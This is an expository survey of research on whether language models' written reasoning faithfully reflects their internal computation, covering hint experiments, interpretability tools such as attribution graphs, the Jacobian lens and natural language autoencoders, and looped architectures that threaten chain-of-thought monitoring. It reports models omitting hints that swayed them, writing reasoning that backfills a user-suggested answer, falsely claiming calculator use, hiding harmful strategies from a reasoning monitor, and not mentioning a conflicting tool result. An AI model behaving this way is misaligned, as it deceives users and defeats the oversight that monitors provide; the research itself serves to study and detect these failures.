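A reasoning trace can also leave out the reason for an answer. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in the trace.

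A hint can also be a pattern in the prompt. The position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' written reasoning never included the pattern and supported whichever option they had chosen.

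Models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often, but still omit many. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

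Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released after that study, in 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Of the six kinds of hint, models acknowledged those that relied on consistency least often, at 35.5 per cent.

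The exact rates depend on who or what judges whether a hint was acknowledged, and on which text is judged. Young classified the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. But final answers are much shorter than the reasoning, so the models may have left out the hint along with most other details. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

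Training can also make omissions more common. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Baker and colleagues based models' rewards partly on what a monitor found in their written reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), a reply to the position paper, found that a hint can change a model's answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. It used a mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. For example, a hint that the answer is A might lead a model to write only the arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to choose A. The text would omit why the model wrote them, but this omission doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. The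 paper treats such cases as incomplete explanations, since any short text must leave out most of a large parallel computation.

That distinction is useful, but omissions can still be harmful. A doctor who relied on the arguments for A would want to know that they came from a remark in the prompt. The reply shows only that researchers can't conclude that the written steps did nothing just because they leave something out.

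The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can mention a hint in a step that makes no difference to its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B descriptions of conflicts in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, with or without a cue that the author was not in the wrong. The cue raised the model's agreement that the author was not in the wrong from 37 to 95 per cent. It also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent, because it had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

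Similar problems occur without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of ordinary questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The two answers can't both be right, so something other than the stated comparison must have contributed to at least one of them. Barez and colleagues report that, in the same research, some models made an error in their reasoning and later continued with the correct value without noting the change. On hard competition problems, some made a nonsensical leap and still reached the right answer.

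### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Hint experiments compare inputs with outputs, but in one case Lindsey and colleagues could also follow a hint through the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a result that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly. They also wrote in the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gave 4. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) The text presents 0.8 as calculated first and 4 as derived from it, but the attribution graph for the 8 in "0.8" shows the reverse order, with 4 leading to 0.8.

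1. Features for "4" pick up the answer that the user suggested.
2. Features for "5" pick up the number by which the model will have to multiply next.
3. Together they activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which gives 0.8.
4. These raise the probability that the model writes "8".

The researchers suppressed each group of features in turn, and the features that depended on it weakened. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, the model wrote reasoning that led to the new number.

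For comparison, the researchers gave the model a similar problem with √0.64, which it can compute. The graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested. In a third version, with the cosine but no suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

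Barez and colleagues cite the case with the suggested answer as an example of reasoning that justifies a conclusion the model already had. The case also shows a limit of tests that alter written steps, like those on three-digit sums. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well continue with 3. The test would then count the step as a cause of the answer, but it would not reveal that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion. A written step can therefore affect what follows and still misrepresent where its content came from.

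The example does not show how common such reasoning is. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. They also could not explain why the model attended to the suggested answer.

### Vectors for named steps

People who read reasoning traces often sort the steps into types, such as planning, computing or checking. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts of such types in the activations. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, where the model must find the shortest round trip through several cities. The simple "nearest-neighbour" strategy of always going to the nearest unvisited city is quick but may miss the shortest trip.

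Lippl and colleagues worked mainly with Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and used four steps.

1. They recorded the activations at layer 17 for every token of the reasoning, and let an algorithm sort them into 50 clusters of similar vectors.
2. For each cluster, they gave GPT-4o 50 sample tokens with the surrounding words and asked it to name the role of those tokens. The names largely agreed with labels that the researchers had assigned by hand.
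3. They averaged the output of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in a cluster. This gave one vector v for each named step.
4. They added a multiple of v to the activations while the model worked on a new problem, so that h became h + αv, and measured whether the named behaviour became more common.

The table shows the largest increase they found for each combination of vector and behaviour at any of the layers and strengths they tried.

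| Injected vector | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of different routes | Words about checking | Words about comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56% | +72% | +104% | +126% |
| Generate a path | +5% | +144% | +25% | +12% |
| Compute a distance | +22% | +37% | +199% | +79% |
| Compare and verify | +38% | +44% | +655% | +1,104% |

Each behaviour increased most with a vector whose name suggested it, so the names are more than loose descriptions of the text. Subtracting the vector for computing a distance made the model less likely to compute one. Some vectors that Lippl and colleagues had extracted from competition mathematics also worked on a different task, leading Phi-4 to try more routes in the travelling salesperson problem.

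Injection showed that one cluster's label was incomplete. The cluster was active mainly on the total length of a route, so it looked like a marker for that number. But adding its vector made the model check and compare its routes much more often, so the cluster also helps to start the next step.

But the vectors are not very specific. The nearest-neighbour vector more than doubled the number of words about comparing, a larger relative increase than in nearest-neighbour routes. Some side effects make sense, since a model that tries more routes has more to compare. Every number in the table is also the largest effect over many settings, so it overstates the effect of a typical injection.

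Combining vectors gave mixed results. Lippl and colleagues took one vector for finding the last point of a path and another for choosing the point with the higher reward. Adding both to Llama-3-8B let the model solve a task requiring both operations almost as well as it did when given worked examples. The same approach failed in some other models.

These results do not establish that Phi-4 runs the algorithm a vector is named after. Prompting the model to visit the nearest city each time would also produce more nearest-neighbour routes, but would not reveal how the network finds the nearest city. Two of the measured behaviours are word counts, which can increase without any real checking. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters do not always correspond to a known algorithm.

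Injecting the vector changes how often the model uses the strategy. Testing whether the model compares distances, as the strategy's name implies, would require changing its representation of one of them. Suppose Phi-4 has reached city A, with B at a distance of 3 and C at a distance of 5. If the network picks the smaller distance, replacing its representation of the distance to B with one for 8 should make it go to C.

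Steering an answer with a concept does not show that the answer normally depends on that concept. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to test dependence in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They recorded which features were active at the answer when the model answered directly and when it first wrote out its reasoning. They then removed the shared features from the direct run. This lowered the probability of the answer, while removing randomly chosen features that were not shared had almost no effect.

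However, the overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of this effect. When the overlap was above its median, the effect was above its own median 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Some of the shared features that mattered most represented concepts that the written reasoning did not mention. Wang and colleagues studied only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so their results don't cover problems for which it needs the written reasoning.

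### Can written reasoning explain an answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain why a model gave an answer. They set four requirements for a faithful explanation.

- Its steps are relevant, so changing one of them can change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning and does not come from some other source.
- The explanation is complete enough to include every critical cause.
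- The steps are sound by the standards of good reasoning.

The fourth requirement, soundness, fits badly with the others. If a model gets a sum wrong because it doesn't carry a digit, an accurate account has to include the mistake. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, but they still list it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary.

The first three are reasonable, and the reasoning about the cosine fails at least two of them, because the answer came from the user's suggestion and the text did not say so. Barez and colleagues expect such failures to persist because a transformer works on many things in parallel, while a text presents one line of thought. For example, a model may have several ways of knowing that 12 × 12 is 144. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which deleting this step from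 the reasoning for √144 left the answer unchanged.

They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, a method or safety argument relied on the text being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent among medical papers, though there were only 35 of those.

The main reply is that written reasoning is informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Barez and colleagues attribute this view to Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, and discuss it as an alternative to their own. If a problem takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text, and those results will help cause the answer.

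The evaluation organisation METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B maths problems they could not solve without help, and a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made a lucky guess unlikely, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

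METR's 131 clues varied in difficulty. An easy one stated the answer. A harder one gave the answer, 4,056, as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text. METR first asked the models to solve each clue without writing out any reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if they were right at most 1 per cent of the time.

In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it. Even with a difficult clue, a model might write out the calculation without saying that it came from a clue. Such reasoning is unfaithful by the stricter standard of the earlier hint experiments, but a reader could still follow how the model got the number.

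Even less may be enough to catch a model that uses a clue. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. Detection worked almost as well for easy clues that a model could understand without written reasoning. This may be partly because the problems were too hard for the models, which makes an answer that follows a failed attempt suspicious in itself.

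These results strongly support the reply, but they have limits. The models often ignored the clues, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them, and it kept only clues that each model could reliably solve in writing. Models in ordinary use may behave differently. The results also concern only whether the text shows the main steps. The text can include a calculation such as 54 + 4,002 without showing how the network added the numbers.

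The two sides disagree less than you would expect from the titles of their papers. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be part of the computation on hard tasks, and recommend judging its faithfulness task by task. METR accepts that models omit things they can work out without writing them down. Both can be right about a single prompt, as in the cosine problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not compute the cosine in one pass, but it could divide 4 by 5, so once it had the suggested answer it no longer needed to do the hard calculation.

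Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 could answer recall questions earlier in their reasoning than smaller ones. If one model passes a test because it has to write out its steps, the same test may reveal less about its successor, which can do more of those steps in a single forward pass. Before relying on a trace, a researcher can ask the model to answer the same question immediately, without written reasoning, both with and without any suggestion in the prompt. If it answers correctly, the text may be optional. If it fails, the text more likely contains results that the model needed, although each result may still depend on steps it never wrote down.

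## Two-step questions: intermediate steps that are never written

If a model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, the intermediate results it needed must have been in its activations. Factual questions that leave out an intermediate fact are a good place to look for them. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and its answer, "Austin", both leave out the name of the state. Most people would think of Texas before answering. A model might also derive Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

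### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes it correctly. In their attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

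The researchers then suppressed these groups of features in the model itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but left the capital-naming features largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-naming features directly, the model continued with something other than a capital.

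In a more specific test, the researchers first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features that represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

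A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would have kept answering "Austin", so the swap is good evidence for a middle step. But the injected features may have been strong enough to outweigh such a link. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than directly from Dallas.

The description "first the state, then its capital" is therefore true of this prompt but incomplete, because it leaves out the shortcut. It also suggests that the model identifies the state before it starts to process the request for a capital. However, the capital-naming features stayed active even when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", and only the choice of which capital to name depends on Texas.

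One prompt can't show how common unwritten intermediate steps are. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies found multi-step recall to varying degrees in different contexts. Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read, so testing many questions requires a quicker way to find the intermediate step.

### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that normally turns the top layer's vector into token scores. This produces a ranked list of words for any layer. The lists are useful near the top of the network but get worse further down, because the method relies on every layer representing a given concept in the same direction.

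Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with a Jacobian. This is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the change in one number of the top layer's vector per small change in one number of the middle layer's vector. They computed such tables on 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

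Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, and h′ is the top layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, they calculated

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

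Averaging a representation's effects over many texts separates the concept from its use in one prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider makes "8" more likely. In most other texts, the same change would raise the probability of "spider" more than that of "8", so the average should label the representation "spider".

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the word the model is about to write.

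The lens assigns every token a direction in activation space, so it can also be used to swap one token's direction for another's. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". They did this at every token position and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping planned rhyme words similarly changed the end of a couplet from "coming fight" to "morning light".

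The "spider" direction might also partly encode "8", in which case the swap would insert the new answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate steps with swapping the answers themselves. If both swaps worked by inserting the answer, they should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent.

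This control needs repeating for each model. Researchers outside Anthropic built the lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and saw broadly similar effects. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, which makes it harder to distinguish the middle step from the answer.

### How often the middle step determines the answer

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the new step in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A model would rarely give these answers by chance, so unwritten middle steps occur in questions other than the Dallas one.

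The rates don't measure what share of questions a model normally answers in two steps. When a swap fails, the model may have used a shortcut, or the swap may have changed only part of the middle step. When a swap succeeds, the injected concept may have overridden a shortcut the model would otherwise have used.

Another experiment tested whether the model uses the same representation to answer different questions. The researchers made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China" in the activations, for prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps worked most often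 for countries and least often for number words, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

A fragment of one memorised sentence would not work in several different questions, so in the successful cases the model has something closer to a variable, whose value different operations can use.

Such variables take up little of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for what a small number of word directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, they built representations of intermediate steps without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split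 each representation into a part inside J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% |
| The part inside J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

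The last row suggests that the remainder had an effect mainly because later layers used it to rebuild the word-like representation. When the researchers prevented this, most of the effect disappeared. For these questions, then, the word-like part matters much more than the remainder, despite its small size.

### What the model loses without these representations

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at every position, over a range of layers. They did not remove the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer.

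Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero with the widest range of layers, while ordinary text prediction declined much less. The model remained fluent, but its predictions sometimes no longer reflected what it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected its performance at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, or judging a text's sentiment or a sentence's grammar. Its performance on trivia questions, analogies, ciphers, summaries, translations and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Suppression affected performance on school word problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.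 This fits the idea that a written result can replace one the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as automatic and the damaged ones as requiring flexible reasoning. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which group a new task will belong to, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing J-space. The finding that automatic tasks don't need J-space would then be true by definition.

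The spared tasks also all let the model choose from a few options or copy words from the text, while the damaged tasks mostly require words that the prompt does not supply. Some of the damage may therefore reflect difficulty retrieving words rather than a loss of reasoning. But this can't easily explain the word problems, where the model has to produce a number whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

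In a more selective intervention, the researchers left J-space in place but disrupted the movement of its contents between token positions. They switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that relayed word directions most strongly and accurately. This changed the most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for randomly chosen heads. But with these heads off, the rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent when the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it detected. These results support the claim that the model can write ordinary text with little help from these representations but needs them for some reports about its own state.

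### Does a list of words amount to a procedure?

The model may not use a word on the list for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and replaced its representation of the passage's language with that of another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but only naming an author depended on it.

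The lens can also miss a step that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. The model must have used some representation of length to break its lines that the lens didn't show.

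Even a complete list would not show how its items relate. "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" could come from a question about the capital of Texas or from one about the state whose capital is Austin. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the lens as treating an activation like a bag of concepts. The lens can also name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a type of attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists. Tools that write full sentences about an activation can express how concepts relate, but they are more likely to confabulate.

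The order in which words appear across the layers adds some of the missing information. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens's top-ranked word is 21 about 70 per cent of the way through the network, then 42, and finally 49 in the last layers. In separate patching experiments, these values influenced the answer at the same depths. A model can also do a calculation while it writes something else. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens listed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

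This is strong evidence that the model goes through the intermediate results in order, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. The model might get from 21 to 42 by doubling, by adding 21 to itself digit by digit, or by looking up a stored answer, and all three would produce the same list. To find out which it uses, researchers would need the kind of analysis that identified the last-digit and rough-size paths for 36 + 59.

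In some cases, the lens lists a word for what the model will do next. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that it had last chosen A, that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and that it should now repeat its choice or switch, answering only with a letter. Before the answer, the lens listed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped the two representations, the model's choice changed in both directions. So "it decides whether to switch, then picks the letter" is a fair description here, although the experiment doesn't show how the model turns the decision into a letter.

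A list of words can identify the variables in a procedure, and swaps can show which of them affect the answer. For two-step recall, that may be all someone wants to know. But a claim that the model follows a particular method of calculation needs more evidence than the list.

### Models that loop before they write

All these intermediate steps fit into one forward pass. A model can take more steps in sequence by writing a chain of thought, but researchers have also built models that take extra steps without writing them down. In CODI, a 2025 training method, the model passes a vector to the next position instead of writing a word, so nobody can directly read that part of its chain of thought.

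Another design, known as a looped transformer or recurrent depth, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before the model produces its next token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), such a model passes nothing between token positions beyond what an ordinary transformer passes, and its extra steps all take place within the processing of each token. The research model Huginn can run its loop up to 64 times per token, while another, Ouro, runs its loop four times.

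In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model uses recurrent depth. The report alarmed safety experts (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*) because companies watch for unwanted behaviour by reading what their models write while reasoning, and nothing inside a loop appears in that text. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

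A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought between the question and the answer, so Kahn's description of the final answer as the only text it produces is misleading. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI announced it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought.

OpenAI has given few details. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but, according to Gizmodo, did not deny that the company had used recurrent depth. He promised to share more about the architecture later. Most specifically, he said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, so if that is right, Astra can carry out at most about twice as many serial steps per token as GPT-4, whether it uses loops or additional layers.

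That figure may describe only how OpenAI currently runs the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it would also be true of a model that uses few loops now but could easily be run with more. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires new layers and more training, whereas some looped models can use more loops than they typically used in training. But extra loops do not always help, and some models get worse beyond the number they were trained on.

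Redwood Research has proposed comparing such designs by how much serial computation a system can do between points where information has to pass through natural language. This would be more informative than whether a model has a loop, because a model with two passes through a short block may have less room for unwritten steps than an ordinary model with many layers.

Steps can also disappear from the text without loops. A few days after the report, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". One of his reasons is that improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have made models much more capable without any written reasoning. The essay does not mention recurrent depth. If one model can answer a question only by writing "Texas", its successor may be able to answer it without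 a written step, even if both have an ordinary architecture.

A loop could, however, make some descriptions of procedures more literally true. The small network that searched trees had learned its climbing step separately in several layers, so the chain ended after the last of those layers. A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so it could in principle apply one learned step repeatedly, as a backward-chaining program does. It doesn't necessarily do this, because each pass could perform a different computation depending on the activations from the previous pass.

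Researchers with access to such a model could test this with the Dallas question by looking for "Texas" after each pass and replacing it with "California" before the next. If the model finds the state on one pass and looks up its capital on the next, making the swap between those passes should change the answer to "Sacramento". Making it one pass later should be too late to change the answer.

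## Text generated from activations: natural language autoencoders on arithmetic and competition problems

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words, such as "Texas" and "capital", and the reader has to work out how the words relate. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into several sentences, which can describe a plan or a method of calculation. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues. If the sentences were reliable, a researcher could read a model's procedure instead of inferring it from swaps and ablations.

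### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it describes, called the target model.

1. The verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. It then writes a few short passages, one token at a time. It sees neither the target's prompt nor its next token.
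2. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the description. A learned matrix and a constant then turn its last vector into an estimate of the activation.
3. The loss is the squared distance between the activation h and the estimate ĥ, averaged over many activations: loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Plain copies of the target can't start training this way, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so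 its summaries were guesses about the activation.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that gave the smallest reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the warm start, since nothing else in the objective rewards readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

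The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8. Each reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

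An activation oracle is trained on questions and answers about activations. A researcher can therefore ask it about one property, but the oracle can also use the question to guess a plausible answer, which an NLA can't do because it receives no question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation involving memorable brand names.

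### Good reconstructions from false sentences

Training rewards any description from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a description only has to identify the activation, so it can be wrong about what the activation does.

An NLA can explain much of the variance in a model's activations with descriptions that are mostly false. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, on Qwen2.5-7B, an NLA warm-started on deliberately false statements explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one warm-started on ordinary summaries. A judge model rated 99.3 per cent of the first NLA's claims about the text as false. One likely reason for its high score is that its descriptions still quoted the last token correctly. An NLA whose warm start covered only the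 end of the text reached 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score.

Training did remove text that carried no information. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, because it was always the same and so couldn't help to distinguish one activation from another. False statements can help with this if they vary with the text. Even in the NLA with ordinary summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

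Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. About 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about other details. Many of the false claims were nearly right. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test can't reliably verify a single claim. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, and the researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

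These checks all compare a description with the text the target model was reading, but there is no such text for a claim about what the model is computing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its definition of faithfulness requires a claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it, but does not cover the computation that follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves state that NLAs cannot currently provide insight into the algorithms a model implements.

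### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Editing a description and observing the effect on the model is a stronger test than reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the newline, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, along with lines of verse that were not in the prompt. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, the intervention at the newline was

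h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is evidence that the activation at the newline influences the last word in Opus 4.6, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is weaker evidence for a plan to rhyme, because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

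In a second experiment, the edit to the description did not include the desired output. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and adding the resulting vector produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

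Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but interpret the result more weakly. The vector encodes the edit's meaning, so adding it may have the same effect as a line in the prompt that announces a penalty for even numbers. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can encode a message in an activation, which could be true even if the original description was inaccurate.

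The descriptions were most useful when another method could check them. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the features for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. A reader of the transcript would have assumed that the model had misreported the tool's output or calculated the answer afterwards.

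### Competition problems in a single pass

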